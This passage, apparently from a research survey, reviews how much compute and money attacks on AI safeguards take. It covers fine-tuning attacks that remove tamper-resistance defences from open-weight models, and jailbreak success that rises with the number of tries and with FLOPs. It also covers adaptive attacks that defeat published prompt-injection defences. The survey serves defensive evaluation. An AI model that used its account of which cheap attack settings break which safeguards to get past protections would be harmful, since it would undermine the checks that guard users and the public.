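FLOPs are therefore the best common unit for tampering attacks, but for prompt attacks on a service they are useful mainly for measuring the attacker's offline work. Recording several units takes little extra effort once the software exists. *AdversariaLLM* automatically records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs. Of the four other tools in its comparison, three record no attack budget, and the fourth records only the time for a whole run.

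### Why a budget needs a date

The compute cost of an attack is the number of FLOPs it needs multiplied by the price per FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the number of FLOPs and cheaper hardware reduces the price of each, so a budget in dollars can go out of date for either reason.

Hardware rents can rise. At $2.74 an hour and 40 per cent of top speed, an H100 delivers about 5.3 × 10^17 FLOPs per dollar. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its rent at $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026, so at 40 per cent of top speed it delivers only about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOPs per dollar. The comparison is rough, because the two rents are six weeks apart and come from different kinds of price data. But the B200's rent had risen 4.7 per cent in a week, and rents for the H100 and the similar H200 had also risen,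 so an attack that cost $1,000 in October could have cost more in December.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

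These figures measure the price of getting answers of a fixed quality from a model. That price can fall because hardware gets cheaper, because better algorithms let a small model match an older and larger one, or because providers cut their prices. The fall helps an attacker who pays to have a model write jailbreaks or training examples. But the $1.50 cost of the fine-tuning run will change only with the price of hardware, because the same run on the same 8-billion-parameter model will still take 7.9 × 10^17 FLOPs. The yearly factor of 13 therefore doesn't apply to it.

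A better attack can use fewer FLOPs, or achieve more with the same number. Qi and colleagues changed two settings in an attack that had worked only some of the time against Tamirisa and colleagues' model. The attack then worked consistently, with the compute unchanged at about 8.8 × 10^17 FLOPs. A budget in FLOPs therefore needs a date, since it reflects the best attacks the red team knew at the time.

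An attack budget is easier to update when prices change if it includes FLOPs. Suppose a safeguard withstood $10,000 of attacks at the H100 rent used here, which is about 5.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 0.7 per cent of the pre-training compute in the example. If the rent later halves, readers can work out that the same attacks cost $5,000. With only the original dollar figure, they would first have to find out which chips the red team used, how efficiently it used them and what it paid.

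## How much fine-tuning the safeguards of released models have withstood

When researchers publish the weights of a protected model, anyone can test how much fine-tuning its safeguard withstands. Tamirisa and colleagues developed one such safeguard, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in 2024, and at least four other teams have since attacked it. Their tests show why a claim such as "withstands 1,000 steps" deserves caution.

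### TAR's claim and its revision

TAR adds a safeguard in two stages. The first scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, so that the model answers questions on the subject about as badly as someone who guesses. Fine-tuning could quickly undo this stage if it were used alone. In the second stage, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps, measures how the copy handles hazardous text, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training also penalises changes to how the model handles ordinary text. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle of attack and adjustment 750 times.

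When the training rewarded wrong predictions from the attacked copy, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the copy then recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead disrupted all 64 steps. The effect also lasted longer than the simulated attacks. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed high. The same attack nearly succeeded in fewer than 20 steps against a model with an older unlearning safeguard.

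According to the September 2024 version of the paper, attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps". The evidence came from the 28 attacks in the earlier cost example, which ran for up to 5,000 steps on a protected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly. RMU is a widely used unlearning method.

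| | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.7 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 24.0 | 31.3 | 54.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

TAR looked far stronger than RMU, though it reduced general knowledge by about 12 percentage points. But an average over 28 attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. If two attacks restored the score to 65 per cent and the other 26 left it at 28.7, the average would still be 31.3. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR did fail against two of the 28 attacks, both of which trained only a small set of added weights. They expected future work to fix this easily.

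A later version of the paper makes the smaller claim of resistance to hundreds of steps, against 26 attacks that run for 500 steps by default. It reports a biosecurity score of 28.1 per cent before attack and 35.2 per cent after.

TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, averaged across five attacks, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

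### The same attacks with different random seeds

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack each was meant to stop. Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The original RepNoise tests presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The published result was within the range of the five runs, so the original team had measured correctly but had seen only one outcome of a process that varies a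 lot.

The results for TAR also depended on chance. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each. Two had apparently failed completely in the original tests, and the third had raised the biosecurity score to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent.

The attacks also became more reliable with a standard training program and, for TAR, with small changes to the settings. Even fine-tuning on ordinary biology text, which TAR was supposed to leave alone, restored much of the biosecurity score, so an attacker might not need hazardous data.

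One failure involved no fine-tuning. The first published TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the standard test, which presented the questions as plain text. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another model read its written answers. The score rose above 45 per cent, which showed that the model had kept more of its knowledge than the standard test could detect.

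In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected model after finding that the supposedly ordinary text in the second stage of training contained many biology documents. Using the chat format no longer revealed more of the new model's knowledge, but the model often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also did worse on tasks unrelated to biology. It scored 5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74 per cent for the unprotected model, and 21 per cent on a programming test, compared with 55. It also answered more harmful requests of other kinds, with the share rising from 4 to 19 per cent on one set.

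TAR seems to have worked partly by causing very large updates in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. This may explain why its strength depended so much on the attacker's settings.

### Ten defences at five learning rates

In 2026, Rosati and colleagues re-tested ten earlier defences alongside their own method, SpecDef. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and counted the training steps until the model answered more than 60 per cent of biosecurity questions correctly. Each figure below is an average over three runs, and most of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

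| | Steps needed at the lowest learning rate | Steps needed at the four higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 93 | 10 to 30 |
| RMU | Not reached in 510 (score 56%) | 23 to 40 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 (score 47%) | 30 to 40 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 (score 31%) | 66 to 126 |

A red team that tried only the lowest learning rate could truthfully report that TAR had withstood 510 steps with almost no loss of protection. At each higher rate tested, TAR failed within a quarter of that number of steps. The learning rate doesn't change the compute used per step, so the successful attacks used less compute than the unsuccessful one. At the highest rate, all ten defences failed within about 130 steps.

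The unprotected model started at 48 per cent and also needed some training to reach 60. At the four higher learning rates, the model protected by TAR needed three to seven times as many steps as the unprotected one, a larger effect than that of RMU or RepNoise. But at the earlier example's price of $1.50 for 1,000 steps, this would raise the attacker's bill from a few cents to between 10 and 20 cents.

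### Models that never learned the subject

TAR is meant to hide knowledge that a model already has. *Deep Ignorance* instead filtered hazardous documents out of the pre-training text. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without.

*Deep Ignorance* then attacked its filtered models with two passes through a collection of papers on hazardous biology, which took nearly 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By the usual estimate this is 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, about 16 times the compute of a typical 1,000-step attack on TAR and about 1/1,800 of the compute for pre-training. The attack used more steps and more different examples than any of the ten earlier studies the paper compares it with. The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with circuit-breaking, the best of the safeguards added after pre-training,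 in every test except one.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the result less favourably. They treat the 305 million tokens as enough to recover what the filter had removed, and estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50. Allowing for some error, they put the cost of undoing the safeguard below $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. On this reading, 10,000 steps are roughly what the attack requires, and the safeguard did not fully withstand them.

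The filter held up well against fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove it. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which can remove a safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text didn't change their score on hazardous biology, but the same fine-tuning quickly made circuit-breaking ineffective.

An attempt to strengthen the filter failed. The researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the last part of pre-training. This made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject but often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing answers on biology tests.

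Guessing is a serious problem for all scores in this field. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the standard set of biosecurity questions right. *Deep Ignorance* therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

Rosati and colleagues re-tested a filtered model that scored 41 per cent at the start. It reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps at one learning rate, but passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps at a rate three times higher. That is far fewer than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results are hard to compare directly. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50 per cent when its training ended, so a score of 60 per cent goes beyond undoing the filter, and some of the gain may be skill at multiple-choice tests.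 At the highest learning rate, where the defences are simplest to compare, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR and five times as long as RMU.

### Filtering measured as a multiple of compute

Several later studies express the effect of filtering as the amount of compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on the removed subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that this is better than comparing losses directly, because equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of learning. For example, reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes much less compute than reducing it from 3 to 2.

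Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied this measure to models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, trained with individual medical tokens removed, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the matching unfiltered model had about 1/30 of the compute. One reason is that document filters leave in the medical passages that often occur in documents on other subjects.

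The factor of 7,000 compares two models before any attack, so it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need. An attacker can fine-tune the filtered model directly on medical text, which teaches medicine much faster than general pre-training does. When Rathi and Radford tried this, the model with token filtering needed 13 times as much text as one protected by RMU to match an unfiltered model. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Since very little fine-tuning undoes RMU, even 13 times as much may not be a lot.

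Filtering might be more useful in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that filtered models resisted fine-tuning more strongly as their size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pre-training compute to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size. These two results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pre-training text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

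Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, removed virus proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The removal made the largest model clearly worse at tasks involving viruses and left it about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored its performance. This took 1.4 × 10^19 to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, which cost $47 to $79 at their rental price of $4 an hour. Restoring a model with 650 million parameters took about a quarter as much compute. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was small compared with the attacker's gain.

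In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content, and kept some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary pre-training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from a factor of 3 for their smallest model to a factor of 20 for this one. The method did little damage to general ability, but some to ability in biology.

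This is the largest improvement over filtering so far, but the attack is still very cheap. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10^16 FLOPs, which an H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed would finish in about 32 seconds, for 2 cents. Filtering alone would delay the same attacker by less than two seconds. These models are tiny by current standards, and the absolute figures would be larger for a model that anyone would want to misuse, but a multiple such as "20 times" still means little without the baseline figure.

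### A common set of attacks

Most of the developers discussed so far chose their own attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues noted that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that in tests by other researchers even the best defences last only several hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make results comparable with *TamperBench*, a shared set of tests. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model to find the most harmful result.

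The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. To count, an attack also had to preserve at least 90 per cent of the model's score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, the search sometimes produced models that complied with every request but did very poorly on the knowledge test. One model's score on it fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

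Every model reached a harmfulness of more than 0.74 under at least one attack. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences. The most effective of these defences, TAR, reduced the highest harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model answered only 18 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. About 8 percentage points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

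Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None of the defences withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In a smaller test on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 64 examples raised harmfulness to 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

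The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of one model under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model, whatever the settings. The weak attack had both fewer steps and a smaller share of harmful data than the full one, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. The results suggest why developers can honestly report that a defence worked in a small test and then see it fail in a larger one.

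*TamperBench* covers defences that make a model refuse, but not filtering of pretraining data, so its results provide little evidence about models such as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Developers of tamper-resistant models have mostly tested them against fine-tuning, since this is the attack they set out to stop. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. They tested two defences, TAR and SEAM, the second of which makes a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. They used two well-known attacks that need no training and almost no compute.

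Before the attacks, the protected models answered fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests in most tests. Afterwards they answered between 16 and 96 per cent. SEAM gave almost no protection on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the more effective attack succeeded on 73 to 96 per cent of requests. TAR held up better, with attack success rates of 26 to 62 per cent.

These figures are somewhat generous to the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the more effective method on each request, and counted the request as answered if any variant worked. But an attacker who first tested the variants on other requests could get 85 per cent of the full effect with ten of them. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models instead of using the ones Tamirisa and colleagues had published. They trained them to protect refusals, with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps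 instead of 64.

SEAM failed because it guards against learning, and the model could already answer the harmful requests but had been refusing them. Kuo and colleagues then added one of their two attacks to the training of both defences, which reduced the success rates by 10 to 20 per cent. Similarly, training against one kind of attack had left TAR vulnerable to others.

### What a higher price is worth

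Most of these failures came from a change in the kind of attack, with no increase in compute. TAR could be defeated by repeating an attack with new random seeds, using a different training program, raising the learning rate or rephrasing the test. SEAM could be defeated by attacks that didn't use fine-tuning. Filtering is the main exception, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and compute.

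Someone who doesn't know which settings work may have to try many of them, as Hossain and colleagues did, but at $1.50 a run, 40 attempts cost only $60. The pattern may also arise partly because academic researchers, who have small budgets, look for cheap attacks and stop once a defence has failed. Nobody has had to spend a million dollars to break one of these safeguards, so there is little evidence about what an attack of that size would achieve against a better one.

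A safeguard that attackers can break still seems valuable in principle if it makes attacks more expensive, and Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may do this in some cases. How valuable it is depends on how much it adds to the cost of an attack and how much it damages the model. TAR added a few cents to the price of an attack, which would deter very few attackers. It also removed most of the model's ability in mathematics, which legitimate users would notice.

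The case for filtering is much stronger. It did little measurable harm to the model's other abilities, and the compute needed to undo it may grow with the size of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attack took one 1,800th of the pre-training compute. If the same share applied to a model that cost $100 million to pre-train, the attacker would have to pay about $55,000 for compute and also find the data. That would deter many individuals, at least until someone published a copy with the safeguard removed, but it would not deter a well-funded group. Researchers disagree about how the share changes with scale, so it could be much smaller or larger.

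A breakable safeguard can also be worthwhile where there is no attacker. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records doesn't want to restore the model's knowledge of weapons and won't search for settings that would. The safeguard only has to survive ordinary use, which the filtered models did easily.

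## How the success of prompt attacks rises with the attacker's spending

Anyone who can send text to a model can try a prompt attack repeatedly, so the attack success rate depends on how many tries the researchers allowed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) put 159 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one attempt at each request, 0.6 per cent succeeded. With up to 100 random variations of each request, 41 per cent succeeded, and with up to 10,000, 78 per cent did.

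The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and random variation. ADV-LLM did better on the first try, but random variation had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a red team that reported only first tries would have misjudged which was more dangerous.

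### Risk against compute

Attempts use different amounts of compute, so Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted attack success against FLOPs. They tested ten models on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request, and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. They used three attacks: ready-made templates, PAIR (in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure) and GCG (which uses the target model's weights to search for a string of text that makes the model comply).

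At the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, the costs per query are:

- Templates: 2 × target's parameters × length of its answer, plus 2 × judge's parameters × length of the text it judges.
- PAIR: the same, plus 2 × attacker model's parameters × length of the text it reads and writes.
- GCG: the same as templates, plus 131 × 2 × target's parameters × length of the prompt. The 131 stands for 128 candidate prompts and an allowance of three for working out which changes look promising.

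An attack stops at its first success. For each limit from zero to ten queries, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated the share of requests that had succeeded, which they call the risk, and the average FLOPs used per request. Plotting risk against average FLOPs gives a risk-compute curve. They summarise the curve with the compute to 50 per cent risk, which is the average FLOPs per request needed for at least half the requests to succeed.

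The table gives this figure in trillions of FLOPs for eight of the models. Where an attack never reached a 50 per cent success rate, the table gives its success rate after ten queries instead. Tulu3 is a family of models with 8 billion parameters, published at four stages of training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 after pre-training only | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu3 after fine-tuning on example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 |
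| Tulu3 after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu3 after final reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Not reached (36%) | 31 | 21 |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The template attack used the least compute on every model. It was also the most successful attack on the finished Tulu3, succeeding on 90 per cent of requests after ten queries, compared with 54 per cent for GCG. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compared attacks by FLOPs and found that prompting methods were usually more efficient than optimisation methods.

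Tulu3 was hardest to attack after fine-tuning on example answers, and the two later stages of training made it easier to attack again. Extra safety training for Qwen3 reduced PAIR's success after ten queries from 98 to 75 per cent but raised GCG's from 36 to 67 per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because the training used prompts in natural language, while GCG produces text unlike those prompts. The compute that template attacks needed to reach 50 per cent risk on the safety-trained Qwen3 varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

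### What ten queries can't show

Ehghaghi and colleagues write "infinity" where an attack didn't reach 50 per cent success, but this means only that ten queries weren't enough. That limit is especially tight for GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original version runs for 500 steps and evaluates 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 evaluations in total. This is 200 times as many as ten steps of 128 candidates. By the formula above, a full run with a 100-token prompt against a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOPs, which costs 78 cents at the H100 speed and rent used earlier.

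An L40S, the chip that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, would take about 3.6 seconds at 40 per cent of its top speed to perform 521 trillion FLOPs, the largest figure in the table. Their GCG runs took longer, between 54 and 180 seconds per request. Even at the higher hourly price of an H100, $2.74, 180 seconds costs 14 cents. Almost anyone could therefore afford the attacks ranked in the table.

It also gives the average compute used per request, counting requests that failed. When GCG had used an average of 504 trillion FLOPs per request on the finished Tulu3, about half the requests had succeeded, so it had used about twice that much compute per success.

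The absolute compute figures may be too low. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the judge's average input at about 2,000 tokens. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs 32 trillion FLOPs to process that input, but the table gives 9 trillion for the whole template attack on the first Tulu3 model. The lengths they state for GCG also imply about four times the compute they report. The stated lengths may be in characters, which could explain the discrepancies because a token of English is about four characters long. The ranking of the attacks would be much the same either way.

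With the stated lengths, the judge uses about nine-tenths of the compute in each template-attack query to an 8-billion-parameter model. Attackers can read the answers themselves instead, and without the judge a GCG query would use about 50 times as much compute as a template query, rather than seven times.

The judge's fixed compute also affects the comparison of model sizes. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50 per cent risk rose 20-fold for GCG and less than threefold for templates. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so much of GCG's increase comes from running a larger model. Success rates after ten queries changed less, falling from 99 to 73 per cent for GCG and from 99 to 94 per cent for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for the similar finding that larger models are not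 consistently more robust, but more attack compute predictably makes attacks more successful.

When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with GCG prompts found on another model, 15 per cent of requests succeeded within ten queries. The rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so more compute of the same kind probably wouldn't have raised it much further. It is unclear how much compute the attack used, because the paper names two different models as the source of the prompts, one 16 times as large as the other.

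None of these figures includes human effort, such as the time people spent writing the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't adapt their attacks to particular defences, and they acknowledge that doing so would probably have made the models look weaker.

### Ten thousand tries

Hughes and colleagues allowed far more tries, up to 10,000 per request. Their attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request, such as odd capital letters, and sends new versions until one works or it reaches the limit. It succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to GPT-4o and 50 per cent of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a Llama model with circuit-breaking it succeeded on 52 per cent, compared with 94 per cent on a similar model without that safeguard. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the way they rose with the number of tries is still informative.

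Many successes came early. With a limit of 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 50 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of $9. Success also depended heavily on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20 per cent of the time.

They found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor. Fitting this curve to the Sonnet results at 100 and 10,000 tries gives a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries divides the left-hand side by about 1.9. The curve gives a success rate of 62 per cent at 1,000 tries and 93 per cent at a million. The 1,000-try figure lies between two measurements, but a million tries is a hundred times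 the number in the last measurement, and nothing in the data shows that the curve continues that far.

Hughes and colleagues tested a shorter extrapolation, fitting the curve to results from up to 1,000 tries and predicting the success rate at 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models where the attack eventually did very well. Such underestimates should concern developers because they make a model look safer than it is.

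### Why the curve bends

If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the share of failures would shrink exponentially, following the earlier formula for repeated tries. It shrinks more slowly because some requests are much harder than others.

Take an invented set in which half the requests succeed on 10 per cent of tries and the other half on 0.1 per cent:

| Tries per request | Overall success rate |
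|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

Between 50 and 100 tries, the attack's success rate seems to level off, because the attack has already worked on the easy requests but on very few of the hard ones. A red team that stopped there might wrongly conclude that half the requests were safe from the attack.

Feng and colleagues use this variation to make forecasts. They send each request 100 times, estimate how the chances of success are spread across requests, and calculate what 1,000 tries would do. They assume that the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If it does, the failure rate at large N is proportional to N^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. Their abstract reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The introduction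 gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

The beta distribution doesn't suit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while many never succeeded in 100. A single beta curve couldn't describe both groups, so the researchers modelled some requests as having no chance of success. But 100 failures can't show that a request's chance of success is zero. A request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 90 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

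Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, went further and argued that there is no fixed power law. He attacked small Qwen models with 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests. On one model, the exponent, which measures how fast the share of unbroken requests falls with more tries, rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. When fitted to the first 100 tries, a power law mispredicted the share still unbroken at larger budgets by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. The beta method was off by a factor of up to about 2, and Biroli's own method by at most 1.2. Because the exponent rises, a fixed power law predicts too many unbroken requests, which fits the underestimates of attack success that Hughes and colleagues saw.

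Success can rise even faster when the attacker adds an optimised string of text to the requests. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that this could make failures shrink exponentially on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but not on a stronger GPT model. Their explanation is that a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success. Biroli's explanation for his own data is that once only the hardest request in a finite list remains, the curve depends on that request alone and becomes exponential, whatever the attack. Longer lists of requests would help separate the two effects.

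Errors by the judge can matter more than the choice of curve. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 tries will almost certainly produce at least one false success on each request. Biroli had people check a sample of answers, and only 14 per cent of those that one common judge had flagged were really harmful, compared with 79 per cent for a stricter judge. Hughes and colleagues checked all their apparent successes by hand, so their high rates are more believable than most.

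A fitted curve can reasonably predict the result of ten times as many tries with the same attack, model, requests and judge, if readers treat the prediction as a likely underestimate. It can't predict the effect of a better attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another published technique, the number of tries needed to reach a 74 per cent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. The curve also doesn't apply to a service that closes an attacker's account after the first few dozen tries.

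### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A provider may want to know whether any of a million different prompts will work when it can test only a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a prompt that fails once can still have a small chance of succeeding on another try. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the answer, without waiting for the model to produce it.

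They then look at the most dangerous prompts in the sample. If the highest chance among n prompts is p, they expect −log p to follow a power law in n. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10^6 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10^4. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have found no harmful answer.

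Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this task, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

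The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many prompts with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The choice was right 63 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent when it made more than a 100-fold difference.

The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, and the prompts always came from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who learn from their failures. The method seems promising for forecasting how often ordinary users will stumble on a harmful answer, but a determined attacker will stop using the kind of prompt that the provider sampled.

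### Attackers who study the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested whether 12 published defences would break, but did not measure how much compute breaking them would take. They gave themselves plenty of compute and adapted their attacks to each defence. Most of the defences were against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

| Defence | How it works | Highest success rate reported for an automated attack |
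|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model against attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret phrase | Above 80% |
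| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares | 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. Many of the original papers had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a rate of 2 per cent against a fixed list of attacks. The tests differ between defences, so the table isn't a ranking.

Besides compute, knowledge of the defence also raised the success rate. Against MELON, an automated search given no information about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one given full details succeeded 95 per cent. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition for human attackers. The more than 500 participants together broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 per cent.

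These results are strong evidence against the reported near-zero rates, but they don't show what a successful attack costs. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard the defences were to break. They also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of chips can break it in 24 hours. That is fair, but needing a day on a cluster would still stop most casual attackers, and a developer who knew the cost could say which attackers the defence would stop.

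Attackers can also use another model to write their prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, and suggests that ordinary prompt writing may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker. If so, a budget in FLOPs or queries is incomplete without the name of the attacking model.

### Compute on the defender's side

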